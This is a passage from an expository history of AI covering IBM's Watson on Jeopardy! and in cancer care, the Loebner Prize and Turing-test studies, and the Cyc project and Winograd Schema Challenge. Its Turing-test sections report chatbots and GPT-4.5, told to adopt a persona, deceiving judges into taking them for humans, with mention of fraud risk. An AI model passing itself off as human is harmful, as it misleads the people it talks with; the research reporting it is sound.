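Another of the team's clues, "Chile shares its longest land border with this country", shows why the weights mattered. A simple search favoured Bolivia because newspapers had often reported its border dispute with Chile. Evidence from geography, matching passages and reliable sources supported Argentina, and with the learned weights Argentina ranked first.

All this took two hours on one processor. Because the system could examine candidates independently of one another, engineers spread the work over about 2,500 processor cores, which cut the time to three to five seconds.

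McClelland's complaint about Deep Fritz, that its play reflected its programmers' intelligence, only partly applies to Watson. Watson learned how much weight to give each kind of evidence, but people decided what counted as evidence and improved the system by studying its mistakes. Welty, a member of the team, described some of these mistakes in a talk, *Engineering Challenges in Building Watson*. Asked which Frenchman was the father of bacteriology, Watson answered with a film title, *How Tasty Was My Little Frenchman*, because one score was far above its normal range, so the engineers capped that score. Asked who in 1824 became the first foreigner to address a joint session of Congress, it answered President Bush, so they added a scorer that compared dates, which favoured Lafayette. When it answered that grasshoppers mainly eat "Kosher", they added a comparison based on grammar. The team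 ran more than 5,500 such experiments in three years. Many of the fixes would have helped with any questions in English, but people found all the faults and wrote all the fixes.

### The match of 2011

Watson played Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful *Jeopardy!* champions, in January 2011 at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, and the matches aired in February. By then Watson ran on 90 servers with 2,880 cores. It finished the two matches with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter, according to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*. Its best answer was right on 75.4% of all the clues and on 94.1% of those it chose to attempt, according to an analysis cited in *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (Noever and McKee, 2026).

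Ferrucci and colleagues had warned that one or two games would be too few to measure how well a system answers questions, because bets and luck affect the score. The tests on thousands of past clues are better evidence, and in them Watson had also performed in the range of past winners.

Viewers could see Watson's three leading answers and its confidence in each, which Lieberman (2011), in *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2*, enjoyed because it revealed something about how Watson worked. Watson made its most famous error in Final Jeopardy, where contestants must answer. The category was US Cities, and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a war hero and whose second largest is named for a battle. The correct answer was Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto, followed by five question marks to signal its low confidence.

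Adams and colleagues attributed this to Watson's never having visited Chicago's airports, which any frequent flier would have known. But encyclopedias also record whom or what the airports are named after, so Watson more likely gave the category too little weight. IBM's team had found that some categories, such as puns, were useless or misleading to a computer, so the system could not treat every category as a strict condition.

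### Was the design reusable?

Ferrucci and colleagues at IBM distinguished Watson, which they had tuned for Jeopardy!, from its underlying design, DeepQA, which they said was not specific to the game. They tested this in 2008 by running the system on TREC questions. Without changes, it answered about 35% correctly. The team then added components from PIQUANT and OpenEphyra and trained a new ranking model on TREC questions. The adapted system scored over 60%, better than either older system, though both had been designed for TREC. Finding and integrating the components took only a few weeks. In a second trial in 2010, accuracy rose from 51% to 67%.

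Watson's TREC result is good evidence for its design but only modest evidence of generality. TREC also asked short factual questions that could be answered from a collection of text, and specialists still had to choose the components and supply the training questions. Adams and colleagues argued that applying Watson's technology to insurance or call-centre support would take substantial reprogramming and human scoring of data, which they compared to performing brain surgery on a person every time he faced a new sort of task. The two sides agree on most of the facts, but IBM thought it impressive that engineers could adapt the system in weeks, while Adams and colleagues objected that it needed engineers at all. This objection matters more for strong AI, because the goal is a machine that learns new jobs by itself.

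The New York Times reported in 2021, in an article excerpted on the apicciano blog at the City University of New York, that Ferrucci had warned colleagues at IBM against promising too much. He told them that Watson was not an all-purpose answer box and might fail a second-grade reading test. IBM nevertheless advertised plans for health care, finance, law and academia the day after the win.

### Watson in medicine

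Medicine was the most prominent of these plans. According to slides hosted by NIST, the US standards agency, the engineers adapting Watson to medicine needed new texts (such as textbooks and clinical guidelines), new training questions with known answers, and new programs for analysing medical language.

Medical questions also required a different kind of reasoning. A Jeopardy! answer usually appears in a single document, but a patient's findings may point to a conclusion that no document states. Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017), in *WatsonPaths*, gave the example of a woman with diabetes, failing kidneys, too little haemoglobin in her blood and red cells of normal size. The diagnosis comes from combining texts, one of which may explain that low haemoglobin indicates anaemia, another that the kidneys produce the hormone erythropoietin, and a third that a lack of this hormone causes anaemia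 with normal-sized cells.

WatsonPaths therefore broke a case into separate findings, asked Watson a short factual question about each, and joined the answers into a network of probabilities. Suppose that a resting tremor indicates Parkinson's disease with strength 0.8 and difficulty in walking indicates it with strength 0.4. Treating the two as independent reasons, the system combined them as

1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.88.

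To build WatsonPaths, the team used a medical dictionary, wrote rules for recognising negations and laboratory values, and had medical students mark the relevant findings in patient descriptions. They trained it on 1,000 questions from preparation material for medical exams and 1,039 medical quiz questions. They then tested it on 500 new multiple-choice questions, for which guessing would score about 20%. Simple text search got 30.6% right, Watson adapted for medicine 42% and WatsonPaths 48%. WatsonPaths improved on the adapted Watson but still missed more than half of the questions.

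Watson for Oncology, the product that reached hospitals, relied more on people. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT published in Scientific American, found that the system's recommendations came entirely from training by doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The doctors worked through hypothetical cases with IBM's engineers and marked treatments as recommended, possible or not recommended. The system then searched the medical literature for studies to show beside the advice. In this respect it was closer to the expert systems of the 1980s than to the machine that beat Jennings, and it was just as laborious to build, with nearly six years of work covering seven types of cancer.

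Watson's literature search could also be misleading. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean surgeon, found that Watson sometimes recommended a drug for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, citing a study of patients whose cancer had spread there.

Researchers mostly evaluated the system by how often it agreed with doctors. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, covers 26 of these studies, in which agreement with teams of specialists ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%. Agreement was generally lower for advanced disease, older patients and places where the recommended drugs were hard to get. A Danish hospital dropped the project after finding agreement in only about a third of cases. Even high agreement would show only that Watson could reproduce existing practice. This was still useful to a hospital in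 Mongolia that had no cancer specialists and followed Watson's suggestions almost every time.

A separate project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston ended without a usable product. The hospital had paid more than $62 million to outside firms, according to Fierce Biotech's *Clouded by MD Anderson audit, IBM Watson unveils new partnerships*. Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* reported that the audit examined the project's management but not the system's scientific merits, so the outcome does not prove that the technology failed. IBM called the pilot a success. But the project's leader, Lynda Chin, told STAT that teaching a machine to read medical records, with their abbreviations and errors, had been much harder than anyone expected.

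DeepQA depended on decades of past Jeopardy! clues with agreed answers to learn how much to trust its evidence. Medicine also lacked such answers in many cases, because doctors often disagree about the best treatment, especially after the first one has failed. IBM sold its health business in 2022, and Current Analysis' *IBM Sells Watson Health* (2022) discussed the sale under the subtitle "Running Before Walking?".

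Watson had mixed results in other fields. An attempt to turn it into a tutor reached what LA School Report called essentially a dead end after five years. In business, the name lasted better than the original machine. By 2021 "Watson" meant a collection of software tools that companies used to automate routine work in accounting, marketing and customer service, according to a New York Times article quoted in History of Information's *How IBM's "Watson" Artificial Intelligence Business Developed since 2007* (2021). Call centres therefore did use Watson, but as tools that people adapted to each use, roughly as Adams and his co-authors had predicted.

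### General models on the same clues

Large language models now answer Jeopardy! clues without Watson's specialized components. *An analysis of Watson vs. BARD vs. ChatGPT* (O'Leary, 2023) tested two general chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's BARD, on the clues from Watson's contest. Both were about as accurate as Watson on the clues where Watson's confidence had been high.

Noever and McKee tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, on 529,939 clues from 41 seasons of the show. The model is a 9-gigabyte file that runs on a single graphics processor. It had to answer every clue and got 67% right, usually in less than a second, but only 58% on wordplay. It scored 65% on clues that aired after its training ended, so it was not mainly repeating answers from its training. Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.8 got 95% of a sample of 300 of these later clues. Claude may have seen some of them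 in training, because the cutoff date was Qwen's, but it also got 96% on a sample of the older clues. Watson got 75.4% of its contest clues right, counting the answers it did not say aloud.

Noever and McKee also asserted, wrongly, that Watson would score zero on such later clues because its builders had fixed its texts in advance. IBM's team measured Watson on past clues kept out of development, and a new clue is usually about an old fact. The real difference is that nobody built the language models for quizzes. They need no separate programs to classify a clue or work out what kind of answer to give, and the same model can also write a letter or a computer program. The complaint about brain surgery therefore applies to them much less than it did to Watson.

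Watson's ability to stay silent has proved harder to match. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, measured how models respond to factual questions they cannot answer correctly. The Jais models mostly admitted that they did not know, but two of the three leading models in the comparison guessed almost every time. The report attributes this partly to benchmarks, most of which count only right answers, so a guess can only help. A wrong answer on Jeopardy! costs money, and IBM designed Watson around that rule.

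## Imitating conversation: the Loebner Prize contests of 2008 and 2009

Ordinary conversation, unlike a quiz, rarely has right answers, and a program's designers cannot know what the other person will bring up. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed conversation as a way to judge whether a machine can think. Starting in 1991, an annual contest called the Loebner Prize put chat programs through a version of his test.

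### Turing's game and his forecast

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought it absurd to answer "Can machines think?" by looking at how people commonly use the words, since that would amount to an opinion poll. He replaced the question with a game. In the first version, as the American AI researcher Douglas Lenat has pointed out, an interrogator tries to tell a man from a woman by exchanging typed messages with both, without seeing them. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. The machine's results are therefore compared with those of a man who was also pretending, whereas in the version that became standard, the machine competes against a person who doesn't have to pretend.

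Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. The machine would then fool at least 30% of interrogators, a figure that many writers have turned into a pass mark, as Marchant (2008) did in *Searching for artificial intelligence*. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this forecast was separate from the criterion. The Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber argues that Turing understood the test to have no time limit, and that a machine passes only if judges cannot statistically distinguish it from a person. That standard is much stricter than the 30% mark, because judges who could not tell the difference would be right only half the time, by guessing.

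Turing was more cautious in a 1952 radio broadcast, putting success at least a hundred years away. Shah and Warwick, who organised the 2008 Loebner contest, recall this in *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel-paired imitation game* (2010).

### Reading, 2008

The prize's founder, Hugh Loebner, had made his money from portable dance floors, and he hoped for a future in which machines did nearly all the work. Each year a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars went to the program the judges found most human, even if no judge had mistaken it for a person.

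Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah ran the 2008 contest at the University of Reading, and Warwick said beforehand that machines were "getting extremely close" to passing. According to Warwick and Shah, judges first talked to thirteen programs one at a time. The six that scored 50 or more were invited to the final, and five took part on 12 October. IOL's *UK university holds AI test* reported that the sixth, Alice, dropped out because nobody could set it up in time.

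In the final, a judge chatted with two hidden parties at once on a split screen for five minutes, which left about two and a half minutes for each conversation. The judge then said whether one, both or neither was a machine, and gave any machine a score from 0 to 100. The organisers had included some pairs of two people or two programs without telling the judges. Floridi, Taddeo and Turilli (2009), in *Turing's Imitation Game*, called this a confusing departure from Turing's design. They were judges, and discovered these pairs only because Turilli became convinced, correctly, that he was talking to two computers.

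Elbot, a program by Fred Roberts of the company Artificial Solutions, fooled 3 of the 12 judges and won the bronze medal. Fooling one more would have brought it to 33%, past the 30% in Turing's forecast. Twelve judges are too few to support much of a conclusion, since the usual 95% confidence interval for Elbot's true rate runs from about 5% to 57%.

Some of the programs' success also depended on their human rivals. The runner-up, Eugene Goostman, fooled one judge, a journalist from The Times. In a reply to a reader of her report *Winner of 2008 Loebner Prize for Artificial Intelligence* (2009), Shah wrote that Eugene's rival in that round was a woman whose first language was not English. Elbot also passed for human against her, but another program, Ultra Hal, did not. So at least two of the programs' successes came partly from judges mistaking her for a machine.

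### Brighton, 2009

The next contest took place in Brighton on 6 September 2009, with three programs, four people and four judges. Each judge had five minutes with one hidden party, then five with the other, and ten more minutes to decide which was human. The screen showed every keystroke, including corrections, as it was typed, so a judge could interrupt a program that began a long prepared speech.

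No program fooled a judge in 2009. David Levy, a figure from the early days of computer chess, won first place with his program Do-Much-More. Shalom Lappin, a computational linguist and one of the judges, wrote in an email that appeared in Language Log's *Our love was real!* (2009) that none of the judges had any trouble telling the people from the programs after the first or second turn. The people changed the subject unpredictably, let the judge take over the conversation, understood pronouns and incomplete sentences, and made typing errors that they then corrected.

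The fall from Elbot's three successes to none does not mean that programs had become worse, because Elbot did not enter in 2009 and the judges had twice as long for each conversation. The programs' human opponents also tried harder. *Mind vs. Machine* (Christian, 2011) recounts how one of them, the American writer Brian Christian, ignored the organisers' advice to just be himself and prepared for months. In one round he made 1,089 keystrokes in five minutes, against 356 by the program Cleverbot. He won the award for the most human human.

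Earlier changes to the rules had also affected the scores. Shah (2009) reported that the highest score any judge gave a program fell from 48 in 2004 to 28 in 2006, and that observers blamed the contest's move away from five-minute conversations with one party at a time. So the yearly results are a poor record of progress.

### How the programs worked

Most of the competing programs descended from ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1964 and 1965. ELIZA imitated a therapist. It searched each message for a known pattern of words and fitted part of the message into a ready-made reply, so "I am unhappy" could produce "Do you think coming here will help you not to be unhappy?" If nothing matched, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Programmers call this method template matching. According to Christian, almost every later chat program,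 including those at Brighton, reworked it.

Later programmers added far more replies and ways of keeping the conversation on topics they had prepared. Levy's program Catherine, which won in 1997, drew one judge into a lively discussion of the Clintons and the Whitewater scandal. As he was leaving, the judge asked whether it needed water or anything before the next round, and it replied with gibberish. In 1996 another program used up three minutes telling jokes to a judge who had said he did not want to hear one.

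Richard Wallace, who won the contest three times with his program Alice, observed that most casual conversation is "stateless", meaning that each reply depends only on the remark before it. A program can therefore keep up small talk without remembering earlier remarks. Jokes suit such a program well. In 2008 one program answered a judge's greeting with "Amen to that" and, when the judge called it an evangelist, replied with a parody of the Lord's Prayer. The judge took it for a person and relaxed, while the real person in the other window gave stiff answers about driving.

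Suppose a program using this method has two rules. If a message mentions a relative, it asks to hear more about that person; otherwise, it changes the subject to films. A judge types that her brother has just moved to Leeds, and the program replies, "Tell me more about your brother." She asks, "Where does he live now?" Her question contains no word for a relative, so the program asks whether she has seen any good films lately. To answer her, it would have needed to remember the first message, recognise that "he" was the brother, and know that people who move to a city then live there. That last fact is the kind of common-sense knowledge that Lenat's Cyc project tried to write down.

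Programmers could patch particular failures, but a judge could always ask something else. Scott Jensen, a judge in the first round of 2008, told each program the colour of his car, asked what colour it was, and asked again in his next message. He reported under Shah's article that only Eugene answered correctly both times. His other questions still revealed at once that Eugene was a program.

The University of Reading's *Jabberwacky Transcripts* (2008) record judges' conversations with Jabberwacky, a program by Rollo Carpenter that reused things earlier users had typed. One judge, Floridi, asked it whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands, and it replied, "We live in eternity. So, yeah, no. We don't believe." He then asked what was wrong with the sentence "The four capitals of the UK are three, Manchester and Liverpool". Jabberwacky answered, "The fourth Gospel is the best", which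 had no visible connection to the question except the word "four". The person in the other window, Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, answered the question about hands by pointing out that the conditions of the test did not allow hand-holding.

### What did the contest measure?

Marvin Minsky called the prize a publicity stunt that did nothing for the field. Hector Levesque, a Canadian specialist in how programs represent knowledge, argued that a contest to fool judges encourages trickery, and he proposed a test that would keep the machine on topic. Shieber argued that coming close was not an achievement, because doing better on a Turing test does not show that a machine is "closer to thinking".

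Critics also said that the contest drew few serious researchers. The prize was usually about $3,000, and only three programs competed in 2009. Artificial Solutions apparently preferred to develop Elbot for paying customers. Researchers did work on dialogue, but on systems for particular tasks. According to Lappin, these systems had improved substantially over the previous 10 to 15 years, while programs for general conversation had not.

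Defenders of the contest replied that programmers cannot prepare for everything in an open conversation, because judges may ask for an opinion, a sum, a story or an explanation of a joke. In Christian's view, Turing chose conversation because judging it is "really a test of everything". Shah and Warwick also saw considerable improvement over ELIZA, since the new programs could recall information and talk about their own supposed interests.

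Christian is right about what judges could ask, but many didn't ask such questions. The contest had long encouraged small talk, as if between strangers on a plane. Floridi and his colleagues thought the programs did as well as they did in Reading because some judges wasted their few minutes on questions like "are you a computer?" and "do you believe in God?" A yes or no to either doesn't help a judge tell a person from a program. They recommended questions that a machine could answer only by understanding their meaning, and suspected that the first such question would almost always be enough to identify the machine. They gave nearly all the programs they talked to a score of zero.

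Better questions would have answered much of the criticism, but the contest rewards deception even when the judge is good. A program that admits it is a computer loses at once, and so does one that is too good at arithmetic. When a judge in Reading asked for the square root of 4,598,998, the human participant guessed something over 2,200 and mentioned having no calculator (the answer is about 2,144.5). Jabberwacky replied "Iraklis", but the correct answer would have identified it as a computer just as surely. Knowledge can also count against people, as in 1991, when three judges decided that Cynthia Clay, an expert on Shakespeare, was a computer, apparently because they thought nobody could know that much about him.

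In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, whose age and nationality excused its mistakes. At an event that Warwick organised, it fooled more than 30% of the judges, and Warwick announced that a machine had passed the Turing test. The result matched Turing's forecast fourteen years late, but judges could still tell the program from a person most of the time.

### Language models take the test

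In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported much stronger results in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Their 284 participants were 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the person. A machine that nobody could distinguish from a human would be chosen about 50% of the time.

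Two of the machines, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, had instructions to act as a young, introverted person who knew internet culture. The experiment also included the same models without this persona, the older GPT-4o, and a version of ELIZA.

| Machine | Share of games in which judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
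| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

ELIZA was included to check the judges. If they had been guessing or paying no attention, it would have won about half its games. Its 23% shows that they could usually recognise a crude program, so guessing or inattention alone does not explain the newer models' high scores. The excitement of 2008 also seems less justified, because a program from the 1960s did about as well with these judges as Elbot did at Reading, where it scored 25%, though the two tests were not identical.

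Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, far more often than chance, so they evidently detected some difference but misjudged which one was human. They mostly paid attention to tone, humour, slang and small errors rather than knowledge or logic, according to La Nación's *La inteligencia artificial logró hacerse pasar por humana*. GPT-4.5's fluent imitation of a shy young person matched their idea of a human better than the real people did.

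The version of the study published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in May 2026 included a second experiment with 15-minute conversations. Two models still won more than half their games, which weakens the objection that five minutes is too short. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, discussing the original paper, did not accept that its conditions were enough to declare the test passed. The judges were ordinary students and internet users with no training in the kind of question that Floridi recommended.

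Independent tests have given mixed but broadly similar results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish, where the researchers expected the language and local culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times, and the model met a criterion that the researchers had registered in advance. The judges did not find the task easy, though so few games cannot rule out that they had a moderate advantage. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into group discussions where everyone was both contestant and judge. Participants sometimes took models for people, although signs of a human author remained detectable.

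When judges fail to spot a model in such tests, they show that it can pass for a stranger in a short typed chat, which matters a great deal for fraud. Jones calls the test a "game about lying for the models", and tells people to be much less confident that they are talking to a human. Passing does not answer Searle's argument, since his Chinese room would also pass, and it is little evidence about whether a machine could do people's jobs. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge with and without its persona, yet its score doubled when the researchers told it to act like a shy young person.

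## Writing down common sense: the Cyc project

Writers leave out facts that every reader already knows, such as that people who move to a city then live there. Douglas Lenat, who ran the company Cycorp in Austin, Texas, thought that programs would stay narrow until somebody gave them these facts, and by 2008 he had spent 24 years writing them down. That year his AI Magazine article "The Voice of the Turtle" listed reasons why a "true strong AI" had not appeared, including the one he had staked his career on, the lack of common-sense knowledge.

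His examples were ordinary sentences. The pen is for writing in "The pen is in the box", but it is an enclosure, such as a playpen, in "The box is in the pen". The grammar is the same in both, so a reader has to know the usual sizes of pens, boxes and playpens, and that a container is bigger than its contents. In another example, a man sees his brother skiing on television. If the story goes on to say that the fool had no coat on, the fool is the brother. If it says that the fool didn't recognise him, the fool is the man watching. To work this out, a reader needs to know that ski slopes are cold, that people mostly watch television indoors, and that a man ought to recognise his own brother.

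Lenat (1995) gave further examples of such facts: you have to be awake to eat, you can't remember events that have not happened yet, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. He thought that even children's encyclopedias would leave these out, since telling them to another person would be confusing or insulting. If he was right, a machine could not simply learn them by reading, though a rival group of researchers expected that it could if it had enough text.

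Lenat's 1976 program AM rediscovered concepts in elementary mathematics, and its successor, Eurisko, designed the fleets he used to win a war-game tournament. Both stopped finding anything interesting once they had exhausted the rules of thumb he had given them. He concluded that people don't get stuck this way because they can draw on an enormous store of everyday knowledge, and in 1984 he started Cyc (from "encyclopedia") to build one.

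### How Cyc stores knowledge

Cyc consists of a vocabulary of concepts, a collection of assertions about them, and programs that draw conclusions from the assertions. Its authors write the assertions in a logical language called CycL. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the rule that people love their children in this form:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

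The symbols mean that for any x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y. CycL can also express much more complicated statements, such as one person's hopes about what another believes. Lenat's team thought the language needed this ability because people say such things all the time, but it makes reasoning slow.

To decide what to write, Cycorp's staff looked at random pieces of text for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. One example is "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". Here "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" is changed to "roof", "its" refers to the barn. So Cyc needs the facts that horses have heads and that barns have roofs but no heads. The staff then made each fact as general as possible, so that "horses have heads" became "animals have heads". They also added related assertions, such as that a horse keeps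 the same head all its life and that two horses never share one.

General rules saved the Cyc team a great deal of work. The team would have needed about 100 million separate statements to record that a moose is not a mouse, and to do the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common types of living thing. Instead, they connected Cyc to the biologists' classification of species and added the single rule that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subdivision of the other.

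Cyc divides its assertions into contexts, called microtheories, because an assertion that is true in one setting may be false in another. It can name several Jedi in the Star Wars context, for example, but none in the real-world one. Contexts also keep assertions short, since those in a context for 2023 need not mention the year. *Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2024) describes a different system that borrowed the idea. The paper notes that separate microtheories can hold incompatible theories of physics, and that a narrower microtheory can inherit everything in a broader one.

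### From six assertions to a smile

To show how Cyc reasons, Lenat and Marcus ask whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Written in logic, the situation is that a person p sees an event e in which p's daughter d walks, and there is no earlier event in which d walked. To show that p is smiling, the program assumes that p is not and looks for a contradiction, which it can find with six rules of thumb.

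| Rule of thumb | What follows |
|---|---|
| A person's daughter is one of their children | d is p's child |
| People love their children | p loves d |
| Anyone who sees an event knows who is doing what | p knows that d is walking |
| Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment | d has accomplished something significant |
| Learning of a loved one's accomplishment makes you happy | p is happy |
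| People smile when something makes them happy | p is smiling |

The last line contradicts the assumption, so the program rejects the assumption and answers yes. It can also explain its answer by printing the steps and the origin of every rule, which Lenat considered Cyc's great advantage.

The logic is sound, but the premises are true only most of the time, so the result is a strong argument, not a proof. The uncertainty grows as arguments get longer, and Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step were 99% reliable and independent of the others, all hundred would hold only 37% of the time (0.99^100). Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against each answer and applies further rules to choose between them, usually preferring the more specific argument. For example, if most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in Fred's Spanish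 town speak Basque, Cyc concludes that Fred probably speaks Basque.

A general method for drawing conclusions from millions of assertions in a language as rich as Cyc's is far too slow to use. The team therefore added specialised programs, each fast at one kind of problem. One works out in advance which things contain which others, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way instead of following a long chain of locations. Cyc had 20 such programs in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. The team kept the general method as a last resort until Lenat noticed that it had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row. In about 2013 he quietly switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

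### Nine hundred person-years

By 2008 the project had taken about 900 person-years. The nearest count of its output comes from David Auerbach's article in the magazine Nautilus, excerpted in Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*. Auerbach wrote that after more than 25 years Cyc contained 5 million assertions, and that Lenat had said it would need 100 million to reason like a human.

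Other counts differ, partly because Cycorp distributed several versions. The version for researchers held over 7 million assertions, according to *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019). *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) reports that the full system has 25 million rules and assertions about 1.5 million concepts.

Lenat never meant people to write all of Cyc's knowledge by hand. A program cannot read well without common sense, so people would have to write enough to get it started, after which it would learn by reading. His 2008 article described the effort as moving away from hand entry and towards using Cyc to help a machine learn. Tools could also use the existing knowledge to help people add to it. One took a new assertion, such as that two horses don't share a leg, and helped its author generalise it step by step to the rule that different physical objects don't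 share parts. Another pointed out older assertions that seemed to contradict the new one, often because the two belonged in different contexts.

These tools helped people write assertions faster but did not replace the writers. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus still described a knowledge base written by hand, with a person checking each assertion before it went in. The work had taken 2,000 person-years by then. If that effort produced 25 million assertions, 100 million would take 8,000 person-years at the same rate, or 160 years for a staff of 50. Hiring more people would not have helped much, since Cycorp found that larger teams generally got less done in total.

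### Lenat's charge against the field, and the replies

Lenat partly blamed his colleagues for the absence of strong AI, because most of them had turned from the problem to theory or short-term applications. Nilsson had made much the same complaint about applications, and it described the field accurately. No other project on Cyc's scale tried to write common sense down by hand. Lenat was still making this charge in 2023, when he and Marcus accused most researchers of looking for a "free lunch" in neural networks.

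Many researchers thought Lenat's approach would fail. One objection was that Cyc suffered from brittleness, the fault it was supposed to cure. Questions in ordinary language never quite match the precise concepts in Cyc, so the system can hold the right fact and still fail to find it. In its *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018), DARPA, the US defence research agency, called Cyc impressive but judged that it had not become a generally useful common-sense service.

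Hand-written knowledge is also never complete. Auerbach's example is the rule that cats have four legs. Some cats have lost one, so the rule needs an exception, which may need exceptions of its own. Cyc could handle any particular exception, since all its rules hold only by default, but somebody had to think of the exception and write it down. McClelland had made a similar point about the bridge table, where no programmer could list in advance everything that might matter.

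The most damaging objection was that nobody outside Cycorp could tell how well Cyc worked. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, and the psychologist Gary Marcus complained in 2015 that no one had published a systematic evaluation of its contents, capacities and limitations. *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) quotes their remark that if Cyc were entirely useless, researchers could at least "stop worrying about whether they are reinventing the wheel". Marcus later wrote an article with Lenat that explains clearly how Cyc works, but it contains no test scores either.

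*Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) questions the diagnosis. This line of work has not produced an AI system that regularly shows common sense, and the paper attributes this to researchers concentrating on knowledge and neglecting other things that people with common sense rely on. Lenat could reply that Cyc was unfinished, and because there was no agreed test and the target was 100 million assertions, he could have kept giving that reply for a very long time.

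### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011 Hector Levesque, the critic of the Loebner Prize, proposed a test of common sense based on a pair of sentences in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. In one, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and in the other because "they" advocated violence. Changing that one verb changes "they" from the councilmen to the demonstrators. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, several of whom helped create the test, tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022).

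Levesque's best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The machine must say whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. If "large" becomes "small", the answer changes. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a trick such as always picking the nearest noun would be right only half the time. The test also excludes pairs that a program could solve from word associations alone. For example, it excludes a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

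Such pairs are hard to write. Davis produced most of them in the summer of 2010, spending an hour a day and finishing three in each session. The standard collection has 285 sentences, and many researchers report results on the first 273. The collection is small for a benchmark but large enough to distinguish people, who score above 90%, from programs that guess.

The only official contest took place in 2016. In what was meant as a qualifying round, six systems tried 60 pronoun problems taken from books and other published text, and the best got 58% right. Most of the others relied on hand-written knowledge. Their builders had entered only what the published examples required, and on new examples they did no better than chance. Scores on the 273 sentences rose quickly after that.

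| System | Year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules applied to web searches | 2018 | 57.1% |
| Small language model built for the task | 2018 | 63.7% |
| BERT, a large language model, with extra training on pronouns | 2019 | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa, an improved BERT, with more such training | 2019 | 90.1% |
| GPT-3, with no extra training | 2020 | 88.3% |
| People, on 143 of the pairs | 2015 | 92.1% |

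In 2019 a researcher named Sharma wrote a reasoning program that solved 84.2% of the 285 sentences when people translated them into logic and supplied the background knowledge. When software did the translating, the program solved fewer than half. The program reasoned well enough, but the software was poor at translating English into logic, the same weakness that DARPA saw in Cyc. A language model avoids this step because it works on the text directly. Cycorp published no score for Cyc.

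### Why the test's authors did not accept the result

Several colleagues had warned that this might happen. In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that very smart engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence and learn nothing about understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student could solve this kind of problem, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the 72.5% system.

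Kocijan and colleagues concluded that Hofstadter had been right. They had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what "it" refers to, a machine would have to do so too. In 37 of the 273 sentences, word associations gave the answer away, as when a tree falls through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. Models that chose the right answer often failed to pick the correct explanation for it from a list. The sentences also covered only a small part of common sense. They almost never required reasoning about what one person believes about another's beliefs, and hardly ever involved crafts or farming.

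A larger test, WinoGrande, was not difficult for long. Paid online workers wrote about 44,000 problems and a program discarded the easy ones, but a model later scored over 91%, against 94% for people. Many of the sentences were also flawed. In one, George chooses a knife over a gun for a duel because it "could partially injure them". *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) compares the challenge with the Turing test, since programs could exploit weaknesses in both without having the intelligence the tests were meant to detect.

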